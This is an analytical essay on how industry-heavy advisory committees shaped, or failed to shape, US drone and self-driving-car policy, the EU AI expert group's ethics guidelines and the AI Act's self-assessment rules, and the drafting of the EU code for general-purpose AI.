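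The privacy groups also faced a legal obstacle. In its 2021 rule on flights over people, the FAA said it had no authority to regulate drones on privacy grounds. Even a committee full of privacy advocates might have failed to change that. The official tasks the FAA wrote for the committee included noise, security and the benefits of drones to society, but not privacy.

However, the committee did make recommendations on other subjects where the FAA lacked authority and other agencies or Congress would have to act, including radio spectrum, the foreign ownership of air carriers and the renewal of a law on stopping hostile drones. Its report discusses privacy, but none of its recommendations is about privacy. That omission is better evidence of the industry majority's influence than the lack of a binding FAA rule, because the committee could have asked Congress to act on privacy and chose not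 to.

The 2025 proposal does not appear to have reversed this. The summary in the FAA's January 2026 notice mentions no duty to assess or disclose effects on privacy, though this is weak evidence because the notice is mainly about collisions. The FAA also asked in the notice whether broadcasting devices could keep their users anonymous, but that question concerns only pilots' privacy.

### What the minority seats were worth

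The dissenters' most certain gain was a public record of their objections. Anyone can read their letters, the privacy memo and the study of pilots' eyesight alongside the committee's report. The EPIC lawsuit over the Drone Advisory Committee shows that outsiders cannot count on such a record.

The final report recorded the objections less prominently than the dissenters wanted. The Air Line Pilots Association said that it had submitted its main objections six times and asked for a note beside each disputed recommendation. The committee's leadership refused, although the report does say that some members strongly disagreed about right of way. The union repeatedly received the reply that the existing wording represented the committee's "general consensus".

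AOPA made a more serious complaint, that the committee's leaders had dismissed an agreement on right of way and put in their own recommendations. A small group that included AOPA's representative had reached the agreement, and the larger flight rules subgroup had approved it. The chairs described the process as transparent, with full meetings and repeated chances to comment. Both accounts could be true, since members can comment on a draft many times without being able to change it. If AOPA's account is right, control of the final draft mattered more than how many seats each group had.

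The pilots' groups may still have had an important influence on the committee's text, which did not recommend compulsory transmitters for crewed aircraft. AOPA thanked the committee for this. The privacy groups' main gain in the text was probably the line about legislation that the news companies disliked.

After the report, the pilots' groups had more leverage than the privacy groups. AOPA represents more than 300,000 people, and preventing collisions is clearly part of the FAA's job. Many people who commented on the proposal shared AOPA's concern, though the comments don't show that its dissent persuaded them. The privacy groups had no comparable membership of pilots and operators, and they were asking the FAA for rules that it said it could not make. They suggested that the agency set up a separate committee for communities and privacy groups, which could choose its own questions. They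 would then not have had to follow an industry agenda, but they would still have needed Congress to give the FAA the power to act on the committee's answers.

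## Did industry advisers shape US rules for self-driving cars?

The 2017 automation committee had an industry majority, but it did not shape the federal rules. It met once, after the government had published voluntary guidance, and the next administration never reconvened it. A second committee, set up in 2024 with at most a third of its seats held by industry, did make recommendations. It asked for better crash data but not for a federal driving test. Companies mostly made their case through consultations, hearings and requests for exemptions, rather than through these committees.

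### The guidance came before the committee

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, published its first guidelines for self-driving vehicles, the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, in September 2016. The policy asked developers to send NHTSA a safety assessment covering 15 areas, including cybersecurity, crash protection, how the vehicle detects objects and what it does when its software fails. For each area, the company would tick a box to say it met the guidance, did not meet it or considered it irrelevant, and a named official would sign. NHTSA expected the assessment at least four months before a new feature began testing on public roads, and another after any major update.

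All of this was voluntary, though NHTSA said it might make the letters compulsory later. NHTSA chose guidance over a binding rule because guidance was faster. The policy's introduction includes thanks to industry leaders, state governments, safety advocates and the travelling public for their advice, but does not separate what each group wanted. Companies may well have influenced the policy, but not through the committee, which did not exist yet.

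Heavy Duty Trucking's *DOT Committee to Offer Autonomous Vehicle Advice* (2016) reported in October that Anthony Foxx, then Secretary of Transportation, planned to set up a committee to advise the department on autonomous vehicles. Foxx sought 15 members but appointed 25. According to The Verge, the committee held its only meeting on 16 January 2017, four days before President Trump took office. Roads & Bridges' *AUTONOMOUS VEHICLES* (2017) reported that it had "fallen entirely dormant" by August. The department closed the committee in 2019 without telling several members, including the vice-chair, saying it could get feedback from interested parties in other ways. The committee had cost $41,244, nearly all of it for federal staff.

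| Date | Federal policy on self-driving cars | Advisory committee |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | NHTSA asks for voluntary safety assessments | Not yet announced |
| January 2017 | 2016 policy in force | First committee meets once |
| Later in 2017 | NHTSA loosens the voluntary assessment | First committee inactive |
| April 2020 | NHTSA rejects safety groups' petition on exemptions | First committee closed |
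| 2021 | NHTSA orders companies to report crashes | Second committee not yet set up |
| December 2024 | Crash reporting continues | Second committee adopts its recommendations |
| April 2025 | Department announces a new framework | Second committee's charter due to run until July 2026 |

Consumer Watchdog and its allies had objected to the number of companies on the first committee. Huffman reported in *Consumer Advocates Blast Make-Up Of Autonomous Vehicle Advisory Panel* that they were especially annoyed that Uber had a seat, because the company had reportedly refused to get the permits California required for testing its cars in San Francisco. Mary Cummings, a Duke University engineer who sat on the committee, told The Verge that it had been "pro industry", which she meant as a reason for a business-friendly administration to keep it. In *The Trump Administration Killed A Driverless Car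 Committee*, Jalopnik also described the membership as "industry-heavy" but thought the companies could help regulators write informed policies.

Seat counts also don't show officials' later ties to industry. Foxx later took a job at Lyft, whose co-founder Foxx had appointed, though this is not evidence of a favour.

In 2017, NHTSA replaced its policy with less demanding guidance, which encouraged companies to publish "Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments" and gave them more freedom to decide how to address each subject. Land Line's *Highway agency revamps self-driving car guidelines* reported that companies did not have to publish an assessment or delay testing until they had, and that the assessments were "not subject to federal approval". The new guidance dropped the four-month wait and, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving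 System Guidance*, the sections on ethics and on registration and certification. The institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the changes and noted that NHTSA "strongly encourages" states not to turn the guidance into law.

The critics had feared that companies would use the committee to weaken federal oversight, but NHTSA loosened its guidance while the committee was idle. This fits the idea that officials' own aims can matter more than a committee's membership. Companies may still have influenced the guidance, since they could approach the department directly. Henry Claypool, a disability policy specialist on the committee, told The Verge that the department's more direct dealings with companies were not a problem, because the industry would have to make the important changes anyway.

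### Who checks the driving software?

US vehicle law already relied on self-certification long before anyone built a self-driving car. NHTSA's 2016 policy describes a system with four main parts:

1. NHTSA writes safety standards for vehicles and equipment, such as air bags and headlights.
2. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet every standard that applies. It does not need NHTSA's approval first.
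3. NHTSA tests a selection of vehicles and parts, and gives priority to those where a failure is most likely to hurt people.
4. If NHTSA finds a dangerous defect, it can order a recall, even if no standard covers the faulty part.

The standards covered very little of what a self-driving system does, because they assumed that a person would drive. A company could therefore sell a self-driving car without any federal test of its software, as long as the car had a conventional design and met the ordinary standards. The company certified the air bags itself, but it did not have to meet any binding requirements for the car's driving before selling it.

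The drone committees wanted to replace government approval with manufacturers' declarations. Carmakers already needed no federal approval, so it was in their interest to keep the existing system and remove the standards that hindered unusual designs.

NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) acknowledges that the agency's regulatory notices had focused more on those vehicle designs than on how well the automated systems drove. For example, the agency had proposed dropping the requirement for advanced air bags in delivery trucks that have no space for people. The proposal was sensible, but it did not establish whether such a truck would stop for a pedestrian.

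NHTSA's 2016 policy had discussed a much stricter system, called "pre-market approval", in two forms. In the full version, the agency would test prototypes, and no company could sell a self-driving vehicle without its approval. In the hybrid version, manufacturers would still certify the features covered by existing standards themselves, but NHTSA, or an outside expert it supervised, would have to approve the rest. As the agency wrote new standards, more features would move to self-certification, leaving approval for the newest technology.

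NHTSA saw several difficulties. There were no agreed measures of safe automated driving, so its engineers would at first have to rely on their own judgement, which manufacturers would struggle to predict. It would also need many more staff and a new law from Congress. The FAA told NHTSA that the aircraft and car industries were very different. The FAA dealt with a few manufacturers that rarely introduced an entirely new airliner, while carmakers bring out new models every year.

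The 2021 drone committee later made much the same argument against type certification. For self-driving cars, the argument came from a regulator, which doesn't sell cars, so it is harder to dismiss as an industry excuse. But concerns about speed and cost are not a reason for the alternative to approving every model to be no binding test at all, and the hybrid version would have dealt with part of the problem by limiting approval to new features.

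NHTSA also pointed out that a fixed driving test would be easy to cheat. If dummy pedestrians always appeared at the same places on a track, a manufacturer could program the car to slow down there, even if its sensors had detected no one. The agency therefore wanted to vary its tests. However, since the 1970s it had interpreted the law as requiring tests that give identical results under identical conditions, and nobody can recreate a busy street exactly. NHTSA believed it could vary the tests anyway but suggested that Congress confirm this. It had learned about the risk of cheating from manufacturers' conduct on emissions tests, so it did not need companies to tell it.

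The agency asked for public comments on both kinds of approval. The first automation committee could have advised it on them, but the committee met only once. At that meeting, according to The Verge, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith said he hoped to draw attention to simulation and to methods for checking automated systems, but the committee never got to either subject.

### What NHTSA gets instead

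Companies still publish self-assessments. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page links to those of 26 companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Ford and Nvidia, and warns that a listing is not federal approval. Tesla is not listed, which breaks no rule because the scheme is voluntary.

NHTSA does not seem to expect many more responses. When it renewed the scheme in February 2025, it cut its estimate from 20 to 4, according to the paperwork for its *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2025). It estimated that each response would take 600 hours, or 2,400 hours in total. That is a lot of work for a document that nobody has to approve, and a company with a weak safety case has little reason to do it.

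NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, or driver assistance systems that can steer and brake but need a person to watch the road. The order does not require testing, because companies report only after a crash. But unlike a voluntary assessment, it lets the regulator look for patterns that a company might prefer not to disclose.

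### A second committee asks for better data

The Department of Transportation convened its second committee in 2024 to advise on innovation. The committee's report lists 30 members (Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee, 2024). No more than ten came from industry, even counting investors and consultants along with companies and trade associations. Waymo and Aurora, which develop automated driving systems, had seats, as did the carmakers' main trade association. The non-industry members included city and state officials, two union representatives, a fire chief, academics and people from consumer, privacy and disability organisations.

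The department had given the committee a long list of questions about automated driving, including which practices to consider for permits to test and operate the vehicles. To finish within the year, the committee narrowed the list to data, emergency services and jobs. It had put most of the subject aside before it wrote its recommendations, so it did not vote against a federal driving test.

Its main advice on data was that NHTSA should keep and improve the crash reporting order. The order did not collect mileage, so nobody could use it to calculate how often the vehicles crashed per mile. Figures for human drivers were also a flawed comparison because they combined old and new cars on all sorts of roads, while self-driving cars were mostly new and operated in a few places.

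The committee wanted NHTSA to consider adding mileage, ideally by county and type of road, and to ask whether the public would benefit if companies blacked out less of each report. It particularly wanted the time and place of crashes, which can help show whether a badly designed junction played a part. It also asked the department to pay for independent research and to publish crash investigations faster.

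These proposals are useful but cautiously worded. NHTSA should "evaluate" the data, consult on whether to collect more or less of it, minimise the burden on industry and protect trade secrets. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, praised several of these provisions in a comment attached to the report. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued for compulsory reporting in another attached comment. Flannagan thought voluntary reporting might look like "an industry-friendly compromise" but would produce poor analysis, whereas requiring every company to report would let the safest ones prove their safety.

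Another academic member, Bryan Reimer of MIT, went further and suggested that decisions on testing and deployment might weigh benefits against risks as the US drug regulator does. The committee did not adopt this as a recommendation. Mawakana, for Waymo, refused to support the whole of a separate chapter on artificial intelligence, arguing partly that the AI in self-driving cars should not be "prejudged as higher risk" when the department already regulated automated driving "robustly". That description is hard to reconcile with the lack of a federal test for the driving software, though it is more accurate if it refers to recalls and crash reports.

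The committee adopted its chapter on automated driving with no recorded objections, according to minutes from the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (2025). The public could watch the vote online. A Berkeley researcher had led the work on data, with help from Waymo, San Francisco's transport agency, Consumer Reports and Flannagan. Company delegates do not always want weaker wording. At the final meeting, for example, Waymo's representative objected to an edit because it narrowed a statement about data, and the committee restored the broader text.

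Members with a direct interest led the other parts too. A fire chief from Arizona led the section on emergency services, and a representative of the Teamsters, a union with many truck drivers, led the section on jobs. Both sections ended with requests to the department, the first for a plan for how driverless vehicles should interact with emergency crews and the second for a programme to prepare workers for automation. State officials also had seats, and the report recommends training and technical help for state regulators. The committee probably reached agreement partly by giving each group something it wanted and leaving out what would have divided them.

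A committee without an industry majority asked for more information rather than more testing, which is some evidence against the simplest form of the capture argument. But companies still had enough seats to make a unanimous report difficult without their support, and the committee had little time. Its advice on data could also make a future driving standard possible, since a regulator will find it hard to decide how safe self-driving cars must be if it cannot measure their crash rates.

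The committee adopted its report five weeks before another change of administration. Its charter was for two years from July 2024, according to the Department of Transportation's *Notice To Renew the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (TTAC)* (2024), so it would have expired in July 2026 without another renewal.

In 2025, the new administration created a general advisory board whose members all represent the private sector, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Checking In on USDOT Advisory Committees*. The board has talked mainly about privately financed infrastructure, including a new bridge over the Hudson River, so its membership is weak evidence about self-driving policy. It does show that public meetings can have limited value. At one, someone reminded the Secretary of Transportation that the public was watching, so they would keep everything "very high level".

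### Petitions and hearings

A manufacturer that wants to sell a car without ordinary controls may need an exemption from the federal standards. Under the limits in NHTSA's 2016 policy, the agency could exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years if they were as safe as vehicles that met the standard. Some manufacturers told NHTSA that this was too few to produce useful safety data. The agency suggested that Congress could raise the limit to 5,000 vehicles a year for five years, and that NHTSA could require companies to share data in return. It also warned that exemptions should not replace proper rules.

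Safety groups disputed how NHTSA handled these requests. The agency used to check that a request was complete before asking the public to comment on it. In February 2019, five petitioners, including Consumer Reports and the former NHTSA head Joan Claybrook, objected to its plan to drop this check. NHTSA rejected their petition in April 2020, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *U.S. Department of Transportation Enables Carmakers To Bypass Safety Rules* (2020). From then on, the public might have to comment on a request without all the evidence that the vehicle was safe.

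Starting the comment period earlier could save time, and people can still point out what is missing. But outside engineers cannot assess test results that the company has not submitted. The change mattered because General Motors had already asked for an exemption for its self-driving cars, and Consumer Reports thought the request looked incomplete. GM's chief executive had co-chaired the 2017 committee, but the company did not need a committee to apply. The safety groups also lost this dispute without being outvoted by an industry majority.

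Both sides also made their case to Congress. In *Statement of Catherine Chase*, Chase (2020) spoke for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of consumer, health and safety groups and insurers. She told a House subcommittee that Congress should require proven safety equipment and set minimum performance standards for it. She warned against rushing through a law that would let companies sell thousands of exempt vehicles before the technology was ready.

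Chase used automatic emergency braking to argue that voluntary promises do not work. In 2016, 20 carmakers had agreed to put it in most new light vehicles by 2023. In the year to August 2019, only 29% of GM's vehicles and 9.5% of Fiat Chrysler's had it. This showed how slowly some companies moved without a penalty, even though insurers' research had found that the braking system reduced front-to-rear crashes with injuries by 56%. The figures did not prove that the carmakers would break the agreement, because they still had several years left to meet it.

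Five years later, in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, Farrah (2025) also asked the House for federal standards for the design, construction and performance of self-driving vehicles. He leads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, GM, Ford and Uber. He argued that without federal standards, states were making policy that needed national direction, and American companies were at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors with strong government support. He called the framework that the department had announced in April 2025 "a welcome first step".

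The industry wanted more federal regulation in at least one sense. A single national standard would be easier for companies than separate state requirements, and a demanding one would also benefit the public. Chase and Farrah could both support a "performance standard" and still disagree about almost everything in it, including what the car must do, who would run the test and whether the company could start selling the car before the results were known.

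### The Uber crash and the role of the states

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with self-driving features hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents but does not regulate vehicles, considered the cause at a public meeting in November 2019. According to Chase's testimony, the board identified a need for safeguards and regulations for automated vehicles that companies are still testing on public roads. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the death.

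The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the lessons applied to every company testing on public roads and to every official whose work involved automated driving. Another member, Jennifer Homendy, criticised NHTSA directly. She said that its mission was to save lives but that it had put "technology advancement here before saving lives". Chase chose these quotations to support her own campaign for stricter rules, but they give the capture argument disinterested support because they came from investigators who neither sold cars nor competed with Uber.

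A compulsory version of NHTSA's 2016 letter might not have prevented the crash, because Uber would have assessed itself. But it would have required a named official to sign a statement about the company's safety procedures before the tests began. Under the guidance in force in 2018, Uber could test without publishing anything. An independent check of how the company supervised its tests would have been more useful than either the letter or the guidance.

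The federal government's choice left much of the work to the states, which register vehicles, license drivers and write traffic laws. States used that power differently. California required a permit for testing, which officials could refuse or withdraw if a company did not cooperate. By June 2025, 26 states had laws on the deployment of self-driving vehicles, according to Farrah. The second federal committee found that there was still no national agreement on what minimum performance a state should expect or how to measure it. A state could therefore require a permit without having a good test to base it on.

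### Waymo's safety record

The industry's best answer to its critics is that some self-driving cars now have a good safety record, even without a federal driving test. Farrah told Congress that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than human drivers, across 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo later analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

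This is a large amount of driving, and it is much stronger evidence than a company's description of its own safety procedures. It is less informative about deaths, which are rare. Smith, who was vice-chair of the second committee, cited a US rate of 13 road deaths per billion vehicle miles in 2021. At that rate, 270 million miles of ordinary driving would lead to:

13 × 0.27 ≈ 3.5 deaths

With so few expected deaths, one or two crashes could change the comparison considerably. The average also includes motorways and rural roads, so it may not suit a service that mostly drives in cities.

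The choice of "comparable" drivers also matters for injuries. Mawakana told the second committee that safety researchers, insurance experts and developers of self-driving vehicles had published best practices for such comparisons, and that these went a long way towards a consensus. The committee still thought there was no consensus. Developers had therefore helped write the method the public would use to judge their cars. The method may be good, but regulators need the mileage and crash details to repeat the calculation themselves.

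Waymo's record also does not show that other companies' vehicles are safe. The committee warned that safety varied across the industry and that nobody could generalise from one deployment to the rest. A pre-market test would matter most for a new company that has driven few miles and so has no crash statistics.

According to the same Fortune article, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered an area closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. An average over millions of miles can hide a specific weakness, so the state could restrict the cars before a serious crash, despite the company's good overall figures. Neither Waymo's record nor California's action is evidence for or against industry-majority committees, because the only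 federal one on self-driving cars closed without giving any advice.

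## What did the EU's first AI expert group leave out?

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) published ethics guidelines in 2019 that did not list uses of AI to be ruled out. Two members had been asked to draw up such a list, known as "red lines", and one of them says industry representatives got the term removed. The group also asked for no proof of safety beyond a voluntary questionnaire. In 2024 the EU's AI Act banned some of the uses the red lines would have covered, but it lets companies check most kinds of high-risk system themselves.

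### Nine months, nine meetings

The ethics guidelines, the first of the group's two main reports, were for people who build or use AI. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the European Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the Commission had explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines, so the members could not have made them compulsory.

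At the first meeting, on 27 June 2018, Commission officials also told members that the ethical framework had to be practical and must not be "overambitious or theoretical", according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018). They announced who would chair the group. The Commission had settled much of the form of the advice before the experts discussed its content, as the FAA had with its drone committee.

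The group had six months to write a draft and three more to revise it, a timetable some members criticised. It met nine times and aimed for consensus, voting only if that failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent instead, but everyone signed. Smuha argues that these rules prevented any group of members from imposing its views on the others. That is true, but seeking consensus also makes it easier to keep something out of a text than to put it in. Industry had about half the seats, so its members could resist a ban without winning a vote.

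The group published its draft on 18 December 2018. More than 500 comments had arrived when the consultation closed on 1 February, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Members also met officials from national governments, and religious and non-confessional organisations gave their views at a separate meeting.

The comments did change the text. Many readers complained that the draft blurred law and ethics, which could suggest that following voluntary principles could replace obeying the law. A small legal task force went through the document to remove this impression. In the final version, trustworthy AI must be lawful as well as ethical and robust. The group also added a section on what to do when two principles conflict.

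### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining the red lines. According to Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, they held several workshops and named uses that included:

- research on autonomous weapons
- citizen scoring, in which an authority rates people's general conduct
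- automated identification of people by their faces
- AI systems that hide what they are.

Metzinger told the reporters that the many industry representatives had then pushed to have the term "red lines" deleted from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. On the day the final guidelines came out, she praised them in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) as the work of a very diverse group that had tried hard to find consensus. The statement doesn't mention red lines.

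The case against industry therefore rests mainly on the account of two members who were unhappy with the result. Their account is more credible because they came from different parts of the group, and no industry member seems to have contradicted it publicly. The minutes of the first meeting, held before the dispute, are of limited help. They show that members raised concerns about uses such as military systems and discussed setting limits, but they do not identify the speakers or mention red lines.

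AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) already omitted the phrase "red lines", so the public never got to comment on a draft that contained it. The group listed "critical concerns" instead and admitted that its members had not agreed on how serious these concerns were. The table compares the draft with the final guidelines and the later law.

| Use | Public draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 | AI Act, as adopted in 2024 |
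|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Governments should "never" score citizens systematically, though a later passage accepts limited scoring with safeguards | No "never"; scoring needs a clear justification and must be proportionate and fair | Banned for public bodies and companies if it leads to unjustified, disproportionate or out-of-context harm |
| Identification by face | "Strong concerns" unless existing law or core values clearly justify it | Use should be proportionate, with clear rules on when and how it is allowed | Police may not use it live in public places, with exceptions |
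| Hidden AI | People must always know whether they are dealing with a machine | Much the same | Allowed only with disclosure in most cases |
| Autonomous weapons | Fundamental ethical concerns; support for the European Parliament's call for a common legal position | Much the same | Outside the Act, which exempts military systems |

The clearest omission from the final version is the word "never", which the draft used in its passage on government scoring. The draft was inconsistent, because its section on critical concerns objected to large-scale scoring "especially" when it breached fundamental rights, and in narrower cases asked only for transparency and, ideally, an opt-out. The final version settled on the weaker wording.

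In passages that Smuha quotes, the group calls some rights absolute, such as human dignity, and tells developers not to go ahead with a system if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. Metzinger's complaint that the final document contained no non-negotiable principles is therefore slightly too strong. But the guidelines do not name any use that is always unacceptable, so a company that wanted to build a scoring system would have to decide for itself whether its product was acceptable.

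Members' affiliations do not fully explain the group's disagreements. Bergmann, who helped to draw up the red lines, worked for a company. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, reportedly threatened to leave over a different passage, on long-term risks such as artificial consciousness and AI that improves itself without supervision. The group argued about this passage until the last hour of its last meeting, and ended up mentioning such systems in a footnote, with a note that many members considered the risks unrealistic. Smuha observes that on the most disputed points, including long-term risks, members often did not divide by the type of organisation they came from. However, Smuha does not give red lines as an example, so this observation does not refute Metzinger's account.

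### Was it "ethics washing"?

Metzinger called the process "ethics washing", meaning a debate about ethics held to delay or prevent binding law. In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the guidelines as vague and short-sighted, and as a compromise "of which I am not proud". He still thought they were the best in the world on the subject, since he believed that the United States and China had nothing comparable.

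There is some evidence for a delay. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late. DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter laws, had no reason to object. But the Commission set the deadline, and a rushed group might have suspended the discussion without any pressure from companies.

Smuha replies that it is unfair to blame the experts for the non-binding form, which they did not choose, and that they said in both the draft and the final guidelines that these were not a substitute for regulation. The group's next report, published in June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, is a better defence. In it, the group asked governments to explore binding rules for the critical concerns and to consider compulsory traceability, auditability and checks before use for AI that could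 significantly affect people's lives. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that the group spoke out against mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the scoring of citizens.

Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had disagreed over the red lines, were jointly responsible for drafting the proposals on regulation. The group's membership had hardly changed, so the number of industry seats cannot explain why the recommendations were firmer than the guidelines. One possible reason is that the guidelines told companies what to do, whereas the recommendations were addressed to governments, which could still reject or soften them. Bans on weapons and government scoring would also cost most technology companies very little.

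### A questionnaire as proof of safety

The group's main tool for showing that an AI system was trustworthy was an assessment list, a set of questions for the company to answer about its own system. The questions in the 2018 draft included who is accountable if things go wrong, whether a self-learning system has a "stop button", whether the company has planned and tested a fallback for when the system fails, and whether it has arranged an external audit.

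A careful developer could find a real problem by answering these questions, but the list had no pass mark. A company could answer that it had planned no audit and still sell the product, and it didn't have to show its answers to anyone outside the company. This counts as "nothing binding" on the scale used for the other cases. Even the first US policy on self-driving cars went further, since regulators hoped to receive a signed letter under it.

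In the draft, the members described stricter testing than the list required, but all of it was optional. They wrote that ordinary software tests were not enough for AI, that testing should continue after release, and that as diverse a group of people as possible should do it. They suggested deliberately attacking the system and rewarding outsiders who find faults. They also wanted independent evaluators to be able to reproduce a system's results. Since the members already had ideas for stricter tests, the shortage of expertise is a poor explanation for the weak requirement.

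The group had planned to adapt the list to four uses: medical diagnosis, self-driving, insurance premiums and law enforcement. It ran out of time and proposed a trial instead. From June to December 2019, companies and public bodies could try the list and report back through a survey, interviews or an online forum. Bonefeld-Dahl, one of the two members in charge of this part of the guidelines, said the trial would help avoid "unforeseen consequences of policy making".

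The trial could show whether the questions were clear and useful. It was less suited to showing whether they made AI safer, because most respondents were people who had to use the list, not people affected by the AI systems. The group presented the final list in July 2020 as a web tool and a document, and its mandate then ended. The European Commission describes the list as a "self-assessment checklist".

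By then the Commission had moved towards a stricter approach. Its White Paper of February 2020, a policy document preparing for legislation, proposed checking high-risk AI before it went on sale. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, called this the paper's strongest proposal. But they objected to limiting the checks to certain sectors, since harmful software can appear in any sector, and to the paper's omission of autonomous weapons. They also complained that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results and that members had learned about the paper from the press. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

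The Commission, by contrast, says that the group's work was central to its approach and that the group's seven requirements guided the legislation. Both accounts could be right, since officials could have taken the group's general framework and ignored many of its detailed proposals, including one for 720 professorships in AI ethics.

### Which red lines became law?

Article 5 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits certain practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Of the four uses that Metzinger and Bergmann wanted to rule out, citizen scoring came closest to a full ban. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except, under conditions, to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent attack or find suspects in serious cases. Companies that make chatbots must generally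 ensure that users know they are talking to a machine, and the Act does not cover autonomous weapons.

The Act also bans practices that were not on the reported list of red lines, such as most systems that infer people's emotions at work or school, and the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. Its duties for general-purpose models address, in a different form, some of the long-term risks that the group had relegated to a footnote.

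Several institutions pressed for these changes. The Commission's 2021 proposal would already have banned social scoring by public authorities and restricted live facial recognition by police. The EU's data protection authorities wanted the scoring ban to cover companies too, and asked for a general ban on automatically recognising people in public places. Digital rights groups campaigned for similar bans, including Access Now, which had been in the minority on the expert group. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live facial recognition in public without exceptions, but national governments insisted on keeping some police uses.

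Elected bodies can therefore legislate on what an expert group left out. A consumer or rights group that loses an argument among experts can make it again to politicians, who do not need the companies' consent. But this case is only modest evidence that legislatures correct industry influence. The process took five years, and the expert group itself had asked for binding rules in the meantime. The hardest argument over facial recognition was also between the Parliament and governments that wanted the technology for their police, so industry influence was only part of what the Parliament had to overcome.

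### Who checks a high-risk system?

The legislators were more cautious about testing than about bans. The Act treats AI as high-risk in listed uses such as choosing job applicants, marking exams, deciding who gets credit and assessing asylum claims. It lists uses as well as regulated products, which partly answers the objection to a sector-based approach. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

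But for nearly all the listed uses, the maker itself decides whether it has met these requirements. Under the Act's "internal control" procedure, the maker checks its own quality system, compares its technical records with the legal requirements, confirms that its development process matches those records, and then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to test the system before it goes on sale.

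Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the main exception. Their makers may assess the systems themselves only if they fully apply recognised standards or specifications. Otherwise an outside body must do the assessment. AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the checks in those laws, which often involve an outside assessor.

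A recruitment tool thus moves up one level, from a voluntary questionnaire to self-certification. This is a substantial change because authorities can demand the maker's records, order it to fix or withdraw the system, and fine it. But an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects still depends on a test that the maker designed and graded.

In the Act's preamble, the legislators explain that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have more experience with product safety than with the risks of these other systems. US regulators had a similar reason for not approving self-driving cars before sale. It is a fair reason to start slowly, but certifiers will gain little experience with hiring or credit software if no law requires outside assessment of it.

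## How did outside testing fare in the EU's code for general-purpose AI?

The EU's code of practice kept a requirement for outside testing, although the drafters weakened and then strengthened it between drafts. Under the final text of July 2025, the developer of a very advanced AI model must normally have independent experts test it before release. But the developer chooses the experts and still decides whether the model is safe enough. AI companies had better access to the drafters than anyone else, and some of them lobbied against compulsory outside assessment, but the companies won more on reporting than on testing.

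### Separate meetings for developers

The Commission's AI Office invited people to take part in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included AI developers, companies that build products on other companies' models, trade associations, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics.

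The AI Office appointed the code's thirteen drafters as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess the risks of the most advanced models, how to reduce those risks by technical means, and how a company should manage them. The nine experts who led these three groups wrote the final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which contains the rules on outside testing.

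All participants could speak at online working group meetings and send written comments within two weeks. The AI Office received 427 responses to its opening consultation, 354 to the first draft and 336 to the second (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025, introduction to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

Developers could do all of this and also attend separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs in each drafting round. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a public draft, and the Commission scheduled the fourth round for late March 2025. The Commission justified the workshops by saying the code was mainly for these companies.

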